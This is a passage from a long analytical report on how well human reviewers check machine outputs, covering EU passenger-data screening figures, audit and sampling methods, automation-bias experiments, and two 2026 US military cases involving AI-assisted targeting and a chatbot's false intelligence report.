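|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of passengers | 0.25% | 0.59% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Passed on after review, as a share of passengers | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Share of flags that reviewers dismissed | 84% | 81% | 58% | 59% |

These reviewers clearly don't approve every flag. But some of the flags they dismiss may be genuine matches, because some countries tell their units not to forward matches for offences outside the directive's scope. The number of cases passed on also doesn't show how many were worth passing on. In Germany in 2025, 76,204 transfers were based on alerts for objects, such as stolen passports, and the government has no evaluation of what officers did about them. In 12,819 other cases, officers met the passenger, confirmed that this was the person the police were looking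 for and acted on the alert. Those cases included 1,556 arrests.

Campaigners have overstated what these numbers show. *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes the 67,000 object alerts of 2024 as people whom officers searched without taking further action. The government had said only that it had not evaluated the alerts. Statewatch also divides arrests by the number of records. Since airlines send several records for each passenger, this makes the arrest rate look less than a third of what it is per passenger.

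The German unit has 100 posts. If everyone in them reviewed matches for 220 days a year, each would handle about 11 cases a day. Some staff do other work, including answering thousands of search requests from investigators, so each reviewer probably handles more than that, but still has far more than 20 seconds per case. Germany can manage this workload partly because it screens about 485,000 passengers a day, not ten million, and partly because most of its flags come from lists of people and objects that somebody was already looking for.

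The patterns are harder to assess because the government publishes a single total for the cases passed on after review, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them came from pattern matches. In October 2025, 83 patterns were active, one of them since December 2021, and patterns accounted for fewer than 2% of cases that year. The official figures include no estimate of how many offenders flew without producing a match.

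### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 ruling also restricted how much passenger data EU countries may collect and keep. A country may collect data from all flights within the EU only when it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, and only for a limited time. Otherwise it must limit collection to selected flights for which it can show a need. It may keep all passengers' data for six months, but after that it may keep only the data of passengers with an objectively established link to terrorism or serious crime.

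Nearly three years later, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) found that some countries had started to adapt but there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended that governments reassess their choice of flights at least every six months.

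At the end of 2025 Germany was screening every route into the country from the rest of the EU, and 235 routes out. It screened about 632,000 flights within the EU that year, up from 540,000 in 2024. This may be lawful, because the European Data Protection Board accepts that a country may end up covering all such flights if it has assessed each one individually. Whether Germany complies therefore depends on the quality of its risk assessments, which passengers cannot judge from the published totals.

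Governments also want to extend the system. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* had predicted that the ruling would be a clear obstacle to collecting data on train and bus passengers, because most of those journeys stay within the EU. By January 2026, according to Statewatch, governments were nevertheless discussing whether to include ships, long-distance trains and buses, although several preferred to consolidate the present system first. The Commission was due to publish its second evaluation of the directive in the summer of 2026, but in September its *Passenger name record (PNR)* page still described an evaluation as under way. New rules on passenger data for Switzerland and Iceland took effect on 1 December (Nandkeolyar, 2026, *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland*).

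### Checking what the software left alone

People can look for misses by reading a random sample of unflagged records, but they will seldom find one when relevant records are rare. In the invented agency, 10 of the almost ten million unflagged records are relevant. Twelve analysts could together read 1,000 unflagged records a day, and would find a miss about once every 1,000 days.

Finding no relevant records in a sample would also prove little. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* records contains nothing relevant, the agency can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3 ÷ *n*. After reading 1,000 records and finding none relevant, it could conclude only that the software had probably missed fewer than 30,000 relevant records that day. To lower that limit to 100, analysts would have to read 300,000 records, which would take 25,000 hours.

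Analysts would find missed records much faster by sampling just below the threshold. In the table, the loose setting flags about 40,000 more records than the middle one, and seven of these are relevant. If the twelve analysts drew their daily 1,000 from this group, they would find a relevant record about every six days. They would never find the three relevant records that the software scored very low, and these might be the most important, since a new kind of threat may look nothing like the examples used in training. The agency should therefore draw a small part of the sample from all the records.

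Sampling also intrudes on privacy. The Commission defends passenger screening partly by arguing that nobody looks further at the data of people who produce no match. With sampling, an official would open the records of some of those people because the software had found nothing against them.

Random audits can test the reviewers as well as the software. An independent auditor selects finished cases at random, including dismissed flags, and judges them without seeing the first reviewer's answer. This would expose a reviewer who dismissed every flag, unlike the accuracy figures in the invented example. Auditors of passenger screening can use the records of each review that the 2022 ruling requires units to keep. But the data protection officers and national authorities who inspect those records mainly check whether the processing was lawful, so they may not notice when a reviewer wrongly dismisses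 a trafficker.

To judge accuracy, the auditor needs to know how cases turned out. The European Commission learned that authorities in one member state thought they had no legal basis for telling the Passenger Information Unit what had happened in individual cases. Without this information, a unit cannot find out which of its reviewers' judgements were right.

Another kind of audit, which takes less work, starts from people the police have caught by other means. If a trafficker has been flying in and out of Frankfurt, the auditor can check whether the software flagged any of the trips, and if not, why. Each case tests directly for a miss, but only among offenders who were eventually caught. The audit also needs old data, and in 2025 Germany deleted 585.5 million passenger records when they reached six months, as the ruling's limit on general retention requires. An auditor who learns of the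 trafficker after a year will probably find nothing to check. The agency could keep everyone's bookings for longer, but that would reduce the privacy of millions of innocent passengers.

### Collecting less and limiting the alerts

Suppose the invented agency finds that 80 of its 100 relevant records come from two million of the ten million it collects, and stops collecting the other eight million. At the middle threshold, the software would then flag 2,072 records, which 25 analysts could review. The agency would miss 28 relevant records, eight because the software did not flag them and 20 because the agency no longer collected them.

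The strict threshold in the table leads to slightly more misses (30) but needs only 13 analysts, so raising the threshold looks like the better choice on workload alone. But the agency would still hold ten million records a day, eight million of which it would not collect under the narrower approach.

The main objection is that offenders can switch to travel on which the agency collects no data. The Commission quotes an earlier opinion on an agreement with Canada, in which the Court stated that excluding certain categories of people or areas of origin would hinder the search for unknown suspects among all passengers. Existing gaps in coverage give the objection some support. German law does not cover private flights, and the government does not know how many people enter the country on them. Regularly reassessing routes, as the data protection authorities recommend, would help an agency notice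 such shifts but would give its planners more work.

An agency can also state in advance how many alerts its staff can handle. Thirty analysts at five minutes a flag can review 2,520 a day. If the software sends them 10,090, they must either leave 7,570 unread or cut each review to about 75 seconds. A declared limit forces managers to choose openly between hiring people, collecting less, and raising the threshold and accepting more misses. Someone then has to take responsibility for those misses, which is uncomfortable but better than letting reviews get shorter without anyone deciding they should.

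A limit on reviewers' workload is hardest to keep on busy days, when it matters most. An opponent who learned of the limit could flood the system with decoys. If the agency raised the threshold for review whenever staff were busy, the same booking might lead to a check on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The remedy is to employ more reviewers than an ordinary day requires, though finance ministries are usually reluctant to pay for them.

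### Whether unread data is harmless

Agencies reply that without triage, most of the data would go unread. The invented example supports this. If the 120 analysts picked records at random, they would read about 10,000 a day and find a relevant one every ten days or so. With the software, they see 90 relevant records every day, a gain that far outweighs the 10 it misses.

Researchers from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reached a similar view in a study that GCHQ commissioned. In about:intel, an online forum on intelligence and surveillance, they called data overload the biggest technical challenge facing British intelligence. They also warned that a system must not screen out relevant information just because it is statistically insignificant.

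Agencies can also argue that triage protects privacy because software examines the records so officials don't have to. The European Commission similarly argues that a false positive intrudes on a passenger more than storing data that staff never see does.

The Court of Justice held that giving personal data to a public authority interferes with people's rights whatever the authority does with the data afterwards, even if nobody reads it or suffers any inconvenience. Taken together, bookings can reveal a passenger's relationships, finances and health. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute also regard review by a machine as an intrusion, and point out that automation may bring up data that no person would otherwise have examined.

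Human rights specialists made a broader objection in about:intel when GCHQ published its AI paper in 2021. GCHQ had explained that an analyst must be sure there is no other reasonable way to get the information. The critics answered that a tool may be the only way to learn something and still fail the legal test of being "necessary in a democratic society". By that standard, people's inability to read ten million records a day justifies using software to sort them only if the agency was entitled to collect them.

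This objection is weak against triage of satellite photographs of military depots, which reveal almost nothing about anyone's private life. It is much stronger for messages and travel bookings, where the agency partly caused the overload by collecting so much. Even there, the critics have not shown that reading lawfully collected data at random would be better than triage, but they have shown that an agency should have to justify the size of its collection separately before citing that size as a reason to let software select what people see.

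## What experiments show about people checking machine advice

When an output does reach a reviewer, review makes the result more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add. For a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, this depends on three numbers. The machine errs at rate *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct outputs. Then

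final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part is the errors that the reviewer lets through, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds.

Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those errors and overturns 5% of the correct labels leaves 50 errors and adds 45, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, 70 remain and the reviewer still adds 45, so the review raises the error rate from 10% to 11.5%.

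In the earlier example of approved strikes, the first reviewer's habits reduced errors much more, because that calculation left out the correct recommendations the reviewer rejected.

### Why better machines are harder to improve on

Review improves accuracy only if *c* ÷ *w* is greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. If the machine errs 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one, and more than 99 times as likely if it errs 1% of the time. The table assumes that the reviewer catches half of the errors, and its middle column also assumes that the reviewer overturns 5% of the correct outputs.

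| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of correct outputs the reviewer can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 7.25% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5.45% | 0.5% |

In the last row, human review raises the error rate to more than five times that of the machine alone. The true rate may be even higher, because the errors that remain in very good software are probably the difficult ones to catch.

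The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose an officer reviews only vehicles labelled "launcher". Accepting a wrong label may kill a lorry driver, while rejecting a correct one lets a launcher escape. If the first error is *k* times as bad as the second, review does more good than harm when *k* × *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. For the 1% machine in the table, *k* has to be about 10 or more. A government that sets *k* at 20 should therefore keep the reviewer, even though the total number of errors will rise. For an air-defence crew, the worse error may be overruling a correct missile warning, because that can kill the crew.

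### Missed events and wrong commands

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used a simple flight simulator to measure both forms of automation bias: following wrong advice and missing events the computer did not flag. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them had a computer that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this half that the computer could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

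The computer failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong command on another six. Students with the computer missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the computer also obeyed 65% of the wrong commands, although their instruments showed the correct information.

The aided students still handled more events correctly on average than the others, 88.67 against 83.68, because the computer helped with the remaining 88 events. But the computer would have scored 88 if it had pressed the buttons itself, so the students added only 0.67 of an event per hundred. They corrected about 47% of its 12 errors and mishandled about 5.6% of the events it got right, rates close to those of the reviewer in the first example. Some of those mishandled events were probably lapses rather than decisions to overrule the computer, but they affected the score in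 the same way.

Professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who received a false engine-fire message on a simulated flight. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

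Skitka also investigated whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. In a written exercise, 70 students read that a computer indicated a problem in one engine while the gauges indicated a problem in the other, and were told how reliable each source was. They usually chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the people in the simulator had not checked the gauges before acting. If so, displaying the original photograph next to the software's label should help.

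### A national security task in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a "team member" then suggested an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was fully tested or still in training, and whether its suggestion was right.

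Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, where having a little knowledge of AI makes people more willing to defer to it than having none.

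However, some of the advice was correct, so switching answers does not by itself show automation bias. Participants had also identified barely half of the aircraft in the practice rounds, about as many as they would have by guessing, so they may have had little reason to prefer their own answers.

### Whether people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as a standardised difference (*g*), the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

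People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54), and adding the AI raised it when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

One experiment in the collection used the same design and equally accurate software for different tasks. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the software 69%. When it was identifying birds, the software was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the software 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. But agencies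 most want software for work that it does better than their staff, which is where a reviewer is least likely to add accuracy.

The loss also appeared with generative AI, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined in *AutoAnalysis* using an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). Earlier evidence had left open the possibility that the loss was limited to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

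The second figure is based on only 171 results because few of the experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Because peer review takes time, most of the experiments probably used weaker models than an agency could buy in late 2026. If newer models make fewer errors, the formula suggests that reviewers will find it even harder to improve on them.

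### Cadets and soldiers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 study in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the aircraft task. It compares them with 702 members of the earlier public sample of similar age and education. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy in the practice rounds and knowledge of AI.

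The paper also reports that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that ignoring good advice was far more common than following bad advice. These figures are probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four out of nine, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, which is nearly all of them, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

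An Israeli experiment gives better reason to worry about excessive distrust. Researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. This was especially so when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage ("Black Box Warfare", abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

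This result seems hard to reconcile with officers' accounts of approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each. Both may be accurate, because an experiment can reproduce a screen much more easily than the pressure from a commander who wants more targets or a queue of several hundred names. The participants also knew that researchers were studying them. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that deference is a fixed trait of soldiers.

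### Language models as advisers

A language model's output can include reasons written in fluent prose, so the reader has to judge the argument as well as the answer. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that assessments written by these models sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

In the experiment closest to an analyst's job, participants who had a tool with AI search and summaries produced better assessments under time pressure than participants without it (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*). The researchers gave 30 participants 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, and randomly chose who got the tool. The articles contained conflicting accounts of who was responsible, and about a third were irrelevant.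 Participants had to answer a commander's questions, cite their sources and estimate how likely various statements were. Those with the tool gave probabilities closer to the experts', and they were no more confident in their sources than those without it.

This is evidence that AI helps people find and absorb material, but it does not show whether they notice when the AI misleads them. The sample was also small, and one of the four researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

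In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a question, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but all but one of the models also did "non-trivial harm". In 58.9% of the classified cases, the pattern resembled authority bias, in which people give advice weight because it seems authoritative.

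Medical experiments have tested more professionals. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which a language model's wrong advice significantly distorted doctors' diagnoses. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that, in an earlier trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. People checking a language model's advice can therefore have both a low *c* and a high *w*, and fixing one may worsen the other.

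### Judging first and forced pauses

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two other ways of interrupting a quick decision: a 30-second wait before the advice appeared and a button people had to press to see it. The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

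When the AI's advice was wrong, people using an ordinary display followed it 64% of the time and answered correctly 8% of the time. With the three interruptions, those figures were 48% and 27%. People without any AI answered 49% of the same questions correctly. The three interruptions did not differ significantly from one another.

Yet overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient hardly changed, at 56% with the ordinary display and 57% with the interruptions. Working backwards through the formula shows that the share of the AI's errors that people corrected rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of its correct suggestions that they failed to use also rose, from about 28% to 33%. Correct suggestions were three times as common as errors, so failing to use more of them cancelled most of the gain from correcting errors. The AI alone would have been 75% accurate, better than either group.

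Participants rated the interrupting designs about a third of a point more complex on a five-point scale. With these designs, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly when the AI was wrong, but others did not. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in earlier research, where the interventions that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

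Making analysts wait 30 seconds on each of the invented agency's 10,090 daily flags would take 84 hours, or the working day of 12 analysts. Having them judge each case before seeing the machine's advice takes even longer, because they do the work twice. For a drafted assessment, the analyst would have to write down at least the main conclusion before opening the draft, which uses up some of the time the software was meant to save. Bad arguments can still sway people who judge first, as they did in the 2026 language-model experiment, where participants also answered before seeing the advice.

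Both remedies therefore suit decisions in which accepting a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a correct one, such as strikes on people. For other decisions, an agency could have reviewers judge a random sample of cases before seeing the machine's output. This would take less work and still show how often their independent answers differ from the machine's.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

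The evidence on explanations is mixed. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more when the AI gave explanations, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

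In "Black Box Warfare", explanations made soldiers less averse to the algorithm and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Lower aversion improves accuracy only if most of the extra advice people accept is correct. Suppose that software errs 10% of the time and that, without explanations, a reviewer catches 50% of its errors and overturns 10% of its correct outputs. If, with explanations, the reviewer catches 30% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct outputs, the final error rate falls from 14% to 11.5%. But the reviewer also accepts 70 wrong outputs in every 1,000 instead of 50. The explanations therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong output is more than 2.25 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

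An explanation is more useful if it gives the reviewer something to check. An analyst who is told "the vehicle's length matches a launcher" can measure the vehicle in the photograph. A paragraph on why launchers visit depots would sound equally convincing if the vehicle were a crane lorry.

Displaying the software's confidence takes almost no time, but the gains are small. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Seeing its confidence as well raised accuracy by 7.1 points, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. Both displays increased the gap between how confident people were and how often they were right. *To Trust or to Think* also tested a warning that appeared only when the AI was uncertain, which worked no better than the explanation alone.

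Telling users how thoroughly the software has been tested may be more useful than giving them a confidence score. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The descriptions had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but an agency that overstated its testing would most mislead users who, like them, rely on such descriptions.

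### Training and planted errors

Skitka tested the effect of training on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the computer's commands against the gauges, others learned that they must check them, and a third group also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. The first group obeyed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong commands, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others.

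No form of training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Neither displaying the word "Verify" next to each command nor adding a second crew member affected either kind of error. This is discouraging for agencies that want to improve review by adding a reminder or another signature. Students who received the successful training still obeyed more than two in five wrong commands, and the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasted.

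The West Point results are weaker evidence for training, although Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that they suggest training could be effective. Kahn and colleagues did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. People who choose an army career and get into West Point may already differ from other students. The public sample had also done the task three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

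Planted errors are outputs that an agency knows to be wrong and slips into a reviewer's queue. Experimenters routinely use them to measure reviewers, but these studies did not test whether regular planting makes reviewers more accurate. It might, because a reviewer who expects a few wrong outputs each day has a reason to keep looking. Indirect support comes from a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

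The same expectation could make reviewers too suspicious. If 1% of the real outputs are wrong and the agency plants enough errors to bring the total to 10%, reviewers may learn to doubt outputs more often than the software's real error rate warrants. An agency should therefore check how many known correct outputs reviewers overturn. It must also ensure that a planted target can never reach a strike team, even if the reviewer approves it.

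Planting errors in a reviewer's cases is an easy but imprecise way to measure how many they catch. A reviewer who catches 15 out of 30 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. At five minutes a case, checking those 30 cases takes two and a half hours and produces no intelligence. Pooling results across a team would give a better estimate sooner, although it might hide one careless reviewer.

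### From the laboratory to the agency

Experienced professionals resist wrong advice better than novices do, but not well enough to justify relying on seniority. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

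Real errors may be much rarer than 12 in 40, so these radiologists had more chances than most reviewers to notice that the software was unreliable. But they could not consult a patient's history or ask a colleague. A working analyst may have an intercepted call that contradicts a photograph, and can then catch an error that nobody could find from the photograph alone. The 2026 meta-analysis also found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that recruit them may underestimate how much AI would help trained staff.

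Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer, but some of it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who had not. The doctors may have judged independently, or they may have largely ignored the reports, including any good advice in them.

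Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Neither a rule to trust the machine nor a rule to distrust it would have prevented both this shootdown and the loss of the Tornado in 2003.

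The percentages in these experiments depend on the task, the software and how often it errs, so an agency should not use them directly in its plans. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, called for more research on trust under operational conditions, and Dstl has also expressed doubts about laboratory trials. An agency would get more relevant values of *c* and *w* by auditing a random sample of its own finished cases, where the outcomes are known.

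## Two cases from 2026: the Minab school strike and the Chinese ship report

Two American failures from the 2026 war against Iran are much harder for outsiders to assess than an experiment, in which researchers know the right answer and can count the reviewers' mistakes. Missiles hit a school in Minab, and an intelligence report written with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. In both cases, AI supplied advice that people acted on or nearly acted on. Most of what the public knows about those people comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

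### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an attack destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the provincial governor put the time of the attack at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after American and Israeli forces began bombing.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall was added between the two between 2013 and 2016. The school also gained bright paint and playgrounds, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. The wall was therefore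 at least nine years old, and anyone who compared an old image with a recent one could probably have seen it.

Counts of the dead range from 157 to at least 175. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 and The Philadelphia Inquirer at least 175, while Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gave at least 168. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission said two cruise missiles hit the school in an American airstrike. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...".

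American officials have admitted little on the record. The military opened a formal investigation within two weeks, and Central Command declined to comment while it was under way. Admiral Cooper, who had promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that the administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike. By 11 March, however, unnamed officials had told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary inquiry pointed to American responsibility.

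### Maven and the first day's targets

American planners prepared targets in Iran using the Maven Smart System, which the American data-analysis company Palantir builds. The Pentagon's Maven programme began with software that recognised objects in drone footage. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the programme, told the Carnegie Endowment that an officer who helped lead it wanted a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built into it. The services already had several digital battlefield maps without AI.

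*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that in the Iran campaign Maven combined data from many sources, identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons to attack them. The New York Times reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works alongside Maven to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide whether to strike. By their account, Maven is decision support with a human in the loop.

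Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. That averages one every 86 seconds, but the rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because planners can prepare a list weeks before a war that their own side starts. Bloomberg's sources did say Maven had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

### What investigators reportedly found

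The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but people involved in it described its findings to Bloomberg, whose account EconoTimes summarises. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility. Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) adds old satellite pictures to the reported causes.

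Other leaks suggest that somebody knew, or could have known, that the record was wrong. The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times story reporting that an intelligence analyst had written a note that the site was a school, that planners missed it, and that the military's systems did not exchange the relevant data. In July, three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources believed that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

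These accounts are reasonably consistent. But the sources are anonymous, different accounts may come from the same people, and anyone close to the strike has an interest in who is blamed. Without the inquiry's report, outsiders cannot tell whether the missed note and the ignored warnings concern one mistake or two.

Maven's role in the strike is the most disputed point. Bloomberg's sources said that it recommended the school, while the officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. The Pentagon insists that Maven does not select targets, but software that recommends a site still influences which sites people consider. It would help to know whether Maven ranked the school highly after analysing fresh data or merely passed on an entry that the Defense Intelligence Agency had made years before, and what the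 approving officer's screen displayed, but none of this is public.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though he did not claim to have seen the inquiry. He is very likely right, since Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack, but he did not address whether that person had any way to discover the mistake.

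Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 October to ask when the findings would be released. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections in November. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

### The report on the Chinese ship

In the other failure, in the spring of 2026, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN, which broke the story on 18 September, could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according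 to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The exact wording of the analyst's question is not public.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report circulated across the military and "immediately set off alarm bells".

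Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other source, said aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's text credits the officials. In CNN's version, the person who had used the chatbot did not catch its error.

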